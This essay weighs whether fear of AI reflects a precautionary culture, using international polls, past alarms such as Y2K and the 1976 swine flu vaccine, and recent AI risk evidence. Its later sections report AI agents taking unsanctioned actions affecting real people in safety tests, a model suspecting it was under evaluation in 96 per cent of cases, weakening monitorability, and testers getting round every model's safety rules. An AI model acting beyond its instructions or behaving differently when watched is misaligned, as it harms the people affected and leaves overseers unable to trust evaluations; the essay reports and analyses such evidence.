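*Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in a Gallup poll of 37 countries, positive feelings about AI were more common than negative ones in every country except the United States, Egypt and Palestine. Canada, Britain, Ireland, New Zealand and the Netherlands also ranked near the top for worry. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in Europe and North America. Worldwide, excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and the same people often felt both.

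Polls can seem to contradict each other partly because a person can expect AI to do good overall and still find it alarming. In Pew Research Center's 25-country survey of 2025, Brazil was among the most worried countries, with about half of adults more concerned than excited about AI. Yet GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a poll in which Brazilians were among the most likely to expect AI to improve society.

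One possible reason for the gap is the anxious Western culture that Furedi describes. Gallup Pakistan's *A Divided World Looks to 2026* (2026) reports that people in the West were also gloomier about the coming year, so their worry about AI may be part of a wider mood. Pablo Diego-Rosell, a senior scientist at Gallup, raised a similar possibility in an interview for Gault's *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (2026), though he said the data could not separate feelings about AI from people's wider circumstances. But a gloomy mood can have causes other than a culture of precaution, such as war in the case of Palestinians. A better test would ask the same people about several unrelated technologies, such as vaccines, nuclear power and AI. If Furedi is right, countries that fear one should tend to fear the others, including technologies with good safety records.

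Low trust may also explain public anxiety about AI. Only 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, according to Semafor. In Greece, one of the most worried countries in Pew's 2025 survey, only 22 per cent trusted their country to regulate AI well. People who were enthusiastic about AI generally trusted their country's regulation more, but that could be because enthusiasts think there is less to regulate. One reason to doubt the explanation is that Republicans and Democrats were equally concerned about AI in 2025, even though 54 per cent of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate it and only 36 per cent of Democrats did. Researchers could learn more by interviewing the same people before and after an election, when trust in government often changes quickly but AI does not.

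Worry about jobs is an obvious possible cause, since rich countries have more of the office work that AI can do. *More People Expect AI To Cut Jobs Than Add Them, Pew Finds* (Southern, 2026) reports that people in high-income countries were more likely than those in middle-income countries to expect AI to reduce jobs. But people seem to expect others to lose their jobs. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that 45 to 66 per cent of people, depending on the country, thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created, while only 16 to 27 per cent of workers worried about their own. This does not rule out jobs as a cause, because people may fear for their children or the economy. But if jobs were the main cause, translators and junior programmers should worry much more than plumbers in the same country.

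The explanation most favourable to worried people is that they are better informed. Futurism's *Désabusé et Méfiant* notes that in Pew's 2025 survey about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with less than 15 per cent in the least aware countries. But people can hear a lot about AI without understanding it, and some of what they hear is alarming. A 2025 study by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel in the *Journal of Marketing* measured knowledge more directly and found that people who knew less about AI were keener to use it, largely because it seemed magical to them. Fear of AI's effect on humanity did not explain the difference, so the study only weakly supports the idea that knowledge makes people worry.

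Gallup found that people who often used AI trusted it more and worried less, though Diego-Rosell told Gault that nobody knows which causes which. Worry is still high in rich countries where many people use AI every day. Invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose 60 per cent of people in a rich country use AI daily. If 40 per cent of those users and 70 per cent of everyone else are worried, 52 per cent of the country is worried. Suppose 30 per cent of people in a poorer country use it daily, and 20 per cent of those users and 35 per cent of everyone else are worried. That makes about 31 per cent overall. Daily users worry less than other people in both countries, but something else about the rich country makes both groups more worried.

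Rich Asian countries offer the best clue to what explains the gap in concern between countries. South Koreans are wealthy and well educated, and many have office jobs to lose, so if jobs or information explained the gap, they should worry about as much as Europeans do. In Pew's 2025 survey, only 16 per cent of them were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with about half of Americans and Italians. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also lists Singapore among the optimistic countries. This evidence favours culture or trust as the explanation, and researchers could separate the two by comparing Koreans and Europeans who trust their governments equally. Even if culture explains the gap, the calmer country isn't necessarily the more accurate one, since Americans may worry too much or South Koreans too little.

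## How past alarms turned out

Critics of precaution often assume that most alarms turn out to be false. Durodie argued this in *A question of fear, not chemistry* in 2004, when the European Union permanently banned phthalates, chemicals that soften plastic, from children's toys. He thought the ban responded to public insecurity rather than evidence, and described many worries about chemicals as "conclusions in search of data". If most alarms were false, people would have some reason to doubt the next one before looking into it.

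### Two collections of cases

Wildavsky's posthumous *But is it true?* (1995) examined well-known American scares one by one, from weedkiller on cranberries in 1959 to global warming. Max Boot, reviewing it for the *Wall Street Journal*, thought Wildavsky had shown how journalists and environmentalists whipped up hysteria about "great nondangers".

Some of Wildavsky's verdicts have held up better than others. In 1977 the United States required a warning label on the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Wildavsky questioned whether such experiments could predict cancer in people. Scientists later found that the cancer depended on a mechanism specific to rats, and the United States dropped the label in 2000. He also concluded that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, lakes, crops or health. He was right about most forests but wrong about the most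 sensitive ones. In 1996 a federal research programme reported no known harm to most forests but real damage to spruce and fir high in the eastern mountains, and warned that the damage might spread unless pollution fell.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of its 2001 volume *Late lessons from early warnings*, draws on 14 cases of the opposite kind, involving hazards that governments were mostly slow to control. Effective action usually came years or decades after the first credible warning, and sometimes more than a century after. For example, people had warned about asbestos by 1898, but nobody systematically monitored the health of asbestos workers in the following decades, although the methods existed.

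British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986. For years they reassured the public by citing a lack of evidence of danger, though they had barely looked for any. Cows did pass the disease to their calves, but research on this began only in 1989, and experiments on whether cattle could catch the sheep disease scrapie began only in 1996. Furedi's critique of Donald Rumsfeld leaves out this error of trusting a poor search.

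A hostile review, Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), accepted that governments had ignored sound warnings about asbestos, with devastating results. It objected mainly to the advice that regulators should allow for ignorance, arguing that nobody can guard against a danger they have no reason to suspect. CFCs seem to support the objection, because their effect on the ozone layer came as a complete surprise. The agency answers that chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new, long-lasting and likely to spread everywhere, so any problem would take many years to go away. Those facts could have justified caution even if regulators didn't foresee the ozone hole, though the same test would also have flagged some harmless chemicals.

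The two books conflict less over asbestos than they might seem to, because Wildavsky attacked the scare over asbestos in school buildings, while the agency wrote mainly about people who worked with the dust. Neither collection can show what share of alarms is false, because Wildavsky chose famous scares and the agency chose known harms. The agency did ask industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution, but received none it thought suitable.

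### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tried to fill this gap in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Hansen and Tickner updated the account in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, published in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

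They searched for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a few books, including Wildavsky's. A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", which starts at 67 per cent, that the risk did not exist. For evidence, they preferred reviews by international bodies, then national reviews, then journal articles.

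Only four cases passed. They were the saccharin label, a mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976, American reluctance to let companies irradiate food to kill germs, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a blight returned. Counting the verdicts in their full list gives these totals:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
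| Alarm, but no regulation | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Hair dye and certain cancers |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but this result depends heavily on how they define a false alarm. Their definition excludes the vaccine scare, which was false and did harm, because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but Furedi is writing about a culture and can fairly count the scare.

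The undecided cases matter even more. Of the 32 cases judged either real or false, four were false, or one in eight. If all 32 undecided cases also proved false, the total would be 36 out of 64, or more than half.

In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objected that some of the "real" risks were not proven either. He complained that Hansen and his colleagues had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and had counted an assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that dioxin was dangerous. Such criteria could classify a nonexistent risk as real. Experts also disagree about individual cases. A review in *Resources* of Allan Mazur's book *True Warnings and False Alarms* calls the cranberry alarm false, while Hansen and Tickner list it as undecided.

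The study is good evidence that critics' lists of false alarms are unreliable. It does not show how often alarms in general prove false, even if every verdict were correct, because the sample contains only cases that critics had named. Critics had no reason to name most of the true alarms, and nobody may have written about many small false ones, so the overall rate could be higher or lower than four out of 88.

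The rate of false alarms would also depend on how cautious regulators were. Hansen and Tickner suggest that false alarms are rare partly because agencies work hard to avoid them, and because courts and procedures slow agencies down. If so, a rate that is low under those rules might still rise under the strong version of the precautionary principle, which would have regulators act on much weaker evidence. A fairer study would list alarms when people first raised them, before anyone knew which were right, and follow them all for several decades.

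### The millennium bug

Furedi's example from computing is the millennium bug, or Y2K. Early programmers saved expensive storage by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) describes how a plausible worry about old mainframes spread to personal computers and then to almost anything with a chip, including lifts and vending machines.

The predictions about the millennium bug came from respectable people as well as preachers. Furedi mentions the Wall Street economist Edward Yardeni, who thought the bug could cause a famine in the United States, and a Pentagon consultant who would not rule out a social collapse like those in Rwanda and Bosnia. The consultancy Gartner predicted that 30 per cent of companies worldwide would have a critical software failure.

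Governments and companies spent heavily on Y2K checks and repairs. PMI's *Reflection on Y2K* puts the American government's spending at $8.34 billion and cites Gartner's estimate of $300 billion worldwide. Quiggin puts the world total as high as $500 billion. Almost nothing went wrong when the new year came. Australia and New Zealand were among the first countries to reach it, and the worst failure reported there was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date.

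Furedi took this as proof that "precautionary delusions" can be extremely expensive. He argued that worst-case thinking had turned a technical problem into an apocalyptic threat, but he did not discuss whether the repairs had prevented the failures. John Koskinen, who coordinated the American effort, said they had, and that if everyone had stopped work two years earlier, the world as people knew it would have ended.

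The Y2K fault was real in some systems. EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"* reports that an American missile warning system malfunctioned in a test when engineers turned its clocks forward to 2000. In surveys before the date change, more than 70 per cent of companies said they had already experienced Y2K glitches. A software engineer who replied to a later essay by Quiggin recalled finding faults that would have affected a laboratory company serving millions of patients in Queensland.

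Successful prevention looks just like a false alarm, so the quiet new year in 2000 doesn't by itself show whether the Y2K bug was a serious threat. As an invented example, suppose a manager thinks there was a 50 per cent chance that the bug was serious enough to disrupt a company, and that repairs would have prevented the disruption 95 times in 100. After a quiet new year, the manager should lower the estimate only to about 49 per cent. Now suppose the company had repaired nothing, and that a serious bug would have caused visible trouble nine times in ten. The same quiet new year should then lower the estimate to about 9 per cent. The best evidence of how serious the bug was therefore comes from places that did little to fix it.

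### Countries and firms that did little

Quiggin's main example is Italy. Its official committee on the bug first met in February 1999, and repairs were limited to critical systems. A British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the new year. Italy had no serious trouble, and neither did the many small businesses and schools elsewhere that had made few preparations.

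Defenders of the spending replied that such countries relied less on computers. Quiggin calls this absurd for Italy, and adds that countries with older machines should have suffered more. The defenders also said that latecomers had copied earlier repairs. He answers that copying would not have helped if engineers had to check every device individually, and that if it did help, Australia should have copied too. This is a fair point about Australia, but not every country could have waited for another to go first.

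His evidence about which countries did little to prepare is also weaker than it looks. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* says large corporations in Italy and Spain took the bug seriously even though their governments said less about it in public. *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse* reports that judgments of foreign countries' readiness were often based on scarce or vague data, and that experts may have underestimated how much work those countries did in the final months.

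Large Italian organisations made repairs too, so the comparison with Italy cannot show that banks or air traffic controllers wasted their money, but it does suggest that checking everything else achieved little. The small American firms are a better test of this, since they worked in the same economy as the firms that spent heavily. The official American report said the lack of reported failures among them was partly because firms tend not to report faults they fix quickly. Quiggin replies that repairing faults once they appear is exactly the policy he recommended, "fix on failure". He made an exception for systems that could not safely stop, such as aircraft navigation. But small firms also depended on electricity companies and banks that had made repairs, so their experience does not show what would have happened if nobody had.

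Quiggin also argues that people could have recognised beforehand that the alarm was exaggerated. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to happen during 1999, as computers began to handle dates in 2000, yet nobody reported a critical failure. If ten critical failures had been due, each with a 35 per cent chance of occurring in 1999, the chance of seeing none that year would have been only about 1 per cent. This strongly suggested that the worst predictions were wrong, but it was not conclusive, because engineers had probably repaired the systems with the earliest deadlines first.

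The spending was excessive but not useless, and Quiggin explains the excess better than Furedi does. Managers who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and could face blame or a lawsuit after any breakdown, while those who repaired everything could credit the repairs if nothing happened. The management scholar Stuart Umpleby reports that the head of a large British project privately expected small effects but kept quiet because the project needed the support of worried bosses. Such lawsuits are more common in English-speaking countries, where the panic was greatest, whereas a culture of fear across the whole West would not explain why Italians stayed calm.

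The sellers of Y2K repairs do not explain the alarm either, since Quiggin found that they had amplified a worry that already existed. This finding counts against the simplest version of Barry Glassner's theory. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the Australian Treasury was also sceptical. It thought the most immediate threat was a loss of business and consumer confidence, because firms knew the date and could plan for it.

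Hardly anyone checked afterwards whether the spending on Y2K had been worthwhile. Australia spent an estimated A$12 billion, but its government's 17-page report on the programme did not compare costs with benefits. In *Y2K*, an essay written 25 years later, Quiggin observes that almost nobody has changed their mind.

### Pandemic warnings

Furedi's 2009 article opens with a warning from November 2008, when a security commission at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, said that the threat from diseases such as SARS and bird flu was growing. It said that within 18 months a major outbreak or a bioterrorist attack could turn the recession into a worldwide depression. The commission also imagined a terrorist buying genes to make a germ more dangerous, which Furedi compared to a Hollywood plot. Soon afterwards, a panel told the US Congress that a biological attack on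 the United States was likely by 2013. Furedi presented both warnings as examples of precautionary logic.

No mass biological attack had happened by 2013, so his scepticism about that forecast looks sound. The warning about disease is harder to judge. A new strain of influenza appeared in spring 2009, well within the 18 months, and caused a pandemic. Researchers later estimated that it killed about 150,000 to 575,000 people in its first year, close to the toll of ordinary influenza. It did not cause a depression.

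COVID-19, caused by a close relative of the SARS virus, did damage on the scale that the commission feared. The World Health Organization estimated that it led to about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021, and the world economy shrank sharply in 2020. But the outbreak began more than nine years after the commission's 18 months had ended, so it would be unfair to count the forecast as a success. It was not a clear failure either, because the commission wrote only that an outbreak "could" have this effect and gave no probability.

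The commission could have made a better argument from the historical record. Influenza pandemics had begun in 1918, 1957 and 1968, or about one every 30 years. At that rate, the chance of a pandemic starting was roughly 5 per cent in any 18 months and 33 per cent in any 12 years. Someone who reasoned from probabilities, as Furedi recommends, would have doubted the deadline but still prepared for a pandemic.

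In 1976, American officials relied too heavily on a deadline. That January, 12 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus similar to the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918 and 1919, and one of them died. Some scientists believed major epidemics came every 11 years, which suggested the next was due in 1977. President Gerald Ford said he wanted to "gamble on the side of caution" and asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population.

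The pandemic never came. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials suspended the programme because of a possible link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of the disease and six deaths, and it was several times more common among vaccinated people than among unvaccinated people.

This was a false alarm, but the decision was not foolish. The 1968 pandemic had cost the United States $3.9 billion. If the vaccine could have prevented the whole of a similar loss, the planned $135 million would have been worth spending if the chance of a pandemic was above about 3.5 per cent. The better criticism is that officials barely considered making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, as one member of the advisory committee suggested. Others feared that distribution would take too long, as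 it had in 1957, when huge outbreaks began after people had received only about a quarter of the doses. That was a serious objection, but the committee never properly debated it. Meanwhile, researchers in England infected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed even minor symptoms.

### Using the record to judge a new hazard

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often alarms are false. Even a good figure would only be a starting point for judging AI, because it would depend on which past alarms people compared AI with. People who see AI as another computer fault may compare it with the millennium bug, and those who see it as a new industrial product may compare it with asbestos. According to the review of his book, Mazur offers some rules for estimating whether a new warning is sound, but the odds are still a poor guide to any particular case.

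The millennium bug is a poor model for loss of control over AI. Engineers knew what the fault was, when it would strike and how to remove it. They could also compare results with places like Italy, which took fewer precautions. No such comparison is possible for human extinction, because there is no second world to compare with ours. Smaller dangers can allow one. If some banks let AI agents move money freely while others require a person's approval, regulators can compare their losses, as long as banks must report them. "Fix on failure" would suit many of these uses, but Quiggin's exception for systems that cannot safely stop would still apply.

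People on both sides of the argument about precaution want disagreement among experts to be heard. Quiggin recommends officially appointing someone to argue against the consensus, as the Catholic Church once did with its devil's advocate, who collected evidence against candidates for sainthood. Hansen and Tickner, who think regulators are usually too slow to act, conclude from swine flu and saccharin that experts should not pretend to agree when they don't. An official sceptic in 1976 might have made the committee debate storing the swine flu vaccine. One in Britain ten years later could have asked why nobody was checking whether cows passed mad cow disease to their calves.

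## Whether AI concern and AI policy are precautionary

An official sceptic examining AI in December 2026 would have had plenty of evidence to read, much of it only a few months old. Furedi complains that precautionary people imagine the worst and never ask how likely it is. Whether this is true of people who worry about AI depends on what they worry about. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) distinguishes AI safety from AI doom, and the evidence divides along roughly the same line. Researchers have measured a good deal about how AI systems misbehave, but they can only infer whether such systems could end humanity.

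### Worst cases and measurements

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one of the company's models took unsanctioned actions affecting real people in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, the only ones of such severity that the company found in about 481 million transcripts. The two rates are too far apart to be used to estimate how often agents will cause trouble in ordinary use. But the incidents happened, so this part of the worry does not depend on imagination.

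Chris Painter, president of METR, a research group that tests AI systems, told a U.S. Senate hearing titled "Rogue AI" that policymakers needed reliable information about what people had "actually observed" (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

METR has also examined how Anthropic judges its own models. In August 2026 the company rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their makers did not intend) as low. Its previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary by a security blogger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the rating on a chain of judgments. The company thought it unlikely that its models had strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they had a severe, pervasive and undetected fault. If they did have such a fault, it thought people were only "somewhat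 likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic is reasoning about likelihood, as Furedi recommends, but nobody has measured the likelihoods.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto the review, though it removed nothing.

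A possibilistic thinker would not have written that review, because it concludes that a terrible outcome is unlikely for now. But if the models are safe mainly because they are weak, they will become less safe as they get stronger, and they are getting stronger quickly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models had been improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the acceleration, so outsiders cannot check it.

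Developers also try to catch a misbehaving system while it works, often by having another AI system read its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In one of its tests, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A system that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, so its good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks.

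Some measurements are encouraging. The British government's announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way around the safety rules of a model from one generation, and several hours for a model from the next. They still got around the rules of every system they tested.

The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, concluded in February 2026 that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control altogether, but were improving in relevant areas. Extinction is even further from anything observed so far. *The Problem* (Bensinger and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's case for expecting it. The table compares the main steps of that argument with what people have seen so far.

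| Step | What people have observed | What they still have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| AI's abilities will not stop at the human level | AI has proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians | It will also surpass people in war, business and politics |
| Such an AI will pursue goals | Agents carry out long tasks with little supervision | A stronger system will hold to a goal when people try to stop it |
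| The goals will be the wrong ones | Agents have sometimes acted outside their instructions | Better training will not remove the fault |
| Wrong goals would be lethal | Nothing comparable | Nearly all of it |

In *Exaggerated Fear of AI Is Causing Real Harm*, published in The Batch, the computer scientist Andrew Ng wrote that arguments for extinction amount to "it could happen". He said he could no more disprove them than prove that radio waves from Earth will not attract murderous aliens. This is a reasonable description of the last step of the argument, but it is unfair to the first three, which are supported by some evidence, whereas nobody has any evidence of aliens.

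Ajeya Cotra of METR is much more worried than Ng but agrees that the evidence is thin. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent". Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and they cannot easily tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to do well on safety tests.

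An inference can still be sound. Engineers can predict that a bridge will collapse because they understand steel. Nobody understands AI systems that well, which counts equally against confident forecasts of extinction and confident dismissals of it. Véliz (2026), in *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, recommends asking anyone who offers a figure such as 10 per cent what data it came from. Neither that figure nor LeCun's much lower one comes directly from data.

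### Whose forecasts came true

When people can't measure something, they have to decide whose judgment to trust. Bregman wants them to trust the forecasters with the better record. His best example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who in 2021 was working at a small research nonprofit and had nothing to sell. Kokotajlo wrote an essay predicting that by 2026 AI agents would browse the web and do tasks on their own, and that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots. Both predictions came true.

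Bregman compares him with Ed Zitron, a critic of the AI industry. The engineer Dan Luu checked 26 of Zitron's predictions and found all but one of them wrong. In 2025, for instance, Zitron thought Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive for setting it. A year later, Gemini had 750 million users.

Bregman chose both men after he knew the results. If enough people write essays about the future, one of them will be right by chance. A forecasting tournament is a fairer test because the organisers collect everybody's answers beforehand. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, gave AI only a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.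 AI achieved one in July 2025. A single miss does not discredit these forecasters, since about one in 43 of the events to which good forecasters give a 2.3 per cent chance should happen. But it is some evidence against the hope that calmer people would be more accurate about AI.

Sceptics have also made forecasts about the fear itself. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro predicted in 2023 that alarm about generative AI would follow a "tech panic cycle", peaking and then fading as people got used to the technology. Their precedents included a physician who blamed jazz for tooth decay in 1927. Three years after their prediction, far more people use AI, but the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about it is the same as in 2023. Grady and Castro may yet be right, but they gave no date for the decline, which makes their forecast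 hard to disprove. Their precedents were also all books, records and films, which people feared might damage morals but which, unlike AI, cannot be used to break into computers.

Forecasts closer to actual harm have a mixed record. In May 2026 AISI warned that people's ability to oversee AI systems was likely to erode. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that by December many of the relevant properties were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The 2018 report on malicious uses that Kenan Malik discussed was right to worry about fake videos. It also described a cleaning robot blowing up a finance minister, and no such attack is known to have happened. Warnings are often hard to score because, like the robot example, they are scenarios rather than predictions.

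It also matters who checks a prediction. AISI checked its own warning, and Bregman's claim that the world is five months ahead of *AI 2027* comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario. The scenario ends with AI killing most of humanity in 2030, but the comparison covers how fast AI has improved, and nobody can yet tell whether the ending will come true.

Bregman concedes that the alarmed group's record is in forecasting capabilities. People could forecast those by extending past trends, but there is no such trend for human extinction. Williams notes, for example, that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete half the time has doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every three to four months since 2024.

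Some invented numbers illustrate how much a good record of forecasting AI capabilities can affect an estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody will build AI far beyond human ability by 2035, and raises this to 90 per cent because of Kokotajlo's record. If such an AI would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, the overall risk rises from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent. If it would have a 50 per cent chance, the risk rises from 10 to 45 per cent. The reader's estimate grows four and a half times in both cases. But it is fifty times higher under the second assumption than under the first, and Kokotajlo's success in forecasting chatbots is little help in settling which assumption is right.

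Bregman's two groups also leave some people out. Williams defends a "responsible" scepticism that accepts how fast AI is improving but doubts that it will improve itself into superintelligence within a few years, or transform the world as soon as it becomes superintelligent. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly. Zitron's errors do not count against these views. But Williams admits that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that the best ones concern speed and scale, which leaves the alarmed group right about the direction.

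The record therefore counts strongly against Norman Lewis's claim that AI could never produce anything new. It also weakens the case of anyone who dismissed the danger because they thought capable AI was a long way off. It counts little against critics who expected capable AI and think people will keep control of it.

The strongest forecast of doom has no track record. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) marked the first anniversary of the book of that name with a giveaway "in celebration of still being alive". Their survival does not count against the book, because its forecast applies only once somebody has built a superintelligence. That condition is logically fair, but it means nobody can score the forecast while the answer would still be useful.

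### Talking of doom and building anyway

Rich societies have mostly not held AI back, though we might expect them to if they habitually met change with fear and precaution, as Furedi maintains. In the third quarter of 2026, 53 per cent of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024.

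The main American laws on the most powerful AI systems are state laws that require developers to disclose information. California makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, New York will do the same from January 2027, and Illinois will add independent audits in 2028. None of the three requires a developer to prove that a system is safe before releasing it, so they fall far short of the strong version of the precautionary principle. The European Commission has more power because it can restrict a model's access to the market.

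Companies have imposed some restraint on themselves. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing part of their training after the incidents of the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, so that work on the risks can keep up. At the end of November he announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones.

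People who fear AI most were unimpressed. The AI Futures Project responded in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the plan did not go far enough and that the best course was to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate with China. The group modelled the six-week delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85.

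The 14-day wait may do more, because it applies to every new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development to estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei wants governments to require would delay it by 126. The delays are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. These estimates depend on a forecasting model built by people who expect very fast progress, and if progress is slower, the waits would be less urgent.

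Investors did not treat the announcement as much of a sacrifice. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

A quarrel in October showed that Anthropic's behaviour is mixed. Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety, listed reasons to doubt the company's caution, including deals for $500 billion of computing power and a revised safety policy that dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were under control. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei replied by listing precautions that had cost the company money, such as strong filters against biological misuse and a delay in releasing its Mythos model. He called the computing deals ordinary business, which suggests that the culture is not thoroughly precautionary, since in such a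 culture a $500 billion expansion of a technology that its own maker considers dangerous would not be ordinary.

The public has been more willing than governments to restrain AI. By CNBC's count, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local data centre measures on 3 November 2026, and sided against the data centres in nearly all of them. If enough places follow, this could slow the growth of computing power more than any safety law. But opponents mostly talked about electricity bills, water and air pollution. People can estimate these familiar problems, so the votes look more like an ordinary dispute over a factory than like worst-case thinking. A critic could reply that people cite respectable reasons to justify a vaguer dread. One test would be whether towns that worry about AI oppose data centres more than towns that face the same bills but worry less.

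Furedi has a better reply: a fearful culture can talk of doom and still build. He thinks worst-case thinking leaves people feeling powerless, so he need not expect them to stop anything. *Do we really need to panic about AI?* (Foster, 2026) unintentionally illustrates this. In a video, Bregman warned that AI might kill everyone within five years, then urged viewers to call their representatives. Foster found that ending "ludicrous". A 186-page risk report that concludes the risk is "low" could likewise be a ritual that lets a company carry on as before.

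This reply has the same weakness as his account of the Iraq war: if both restraint and haste fit the diagnosis, no behaviour could count against it. Furedi would do better to say that the culture is precautionary about some things and not others. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are good examples for him, because several European governments restricted them, but AI is a poor one so far.

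Competition is a simpler explanation for why companies keep building AI. Amodei writes that if careful companies refused to build it, they might only leave it to authoritarian powers. Staff at a company in that position can be very frightened and still build as fast as they can, so the company's spending is poor evidence of how afraid they are. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. They were asking for the means to slow down later, which is close to what Sunstein calls buying an option.

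### What caution has cost

Wildavsky would ask what people have lost through caution about AI. There is little evidence on this, partly because there has been little caution to study. Ng reported that some high school students were apprehensive about AI because they had heard it might cause extinction and did not want to be part of that. The students were taking courses designed by a company in which his fund had invested, and he did not say how many were apprehensive or whether any chose another career. He also feared that governments would hold back open-source developers by requiring licences for large models. The United States still does not require such licences, so that harm remains hypothetical.

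There are much better numbers for driverless taxis. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that by June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same roads. A city that keeps them out because they might be dangerous is probably accepting injuries it could avoid, so Wildavsky's argument applies to it directly.

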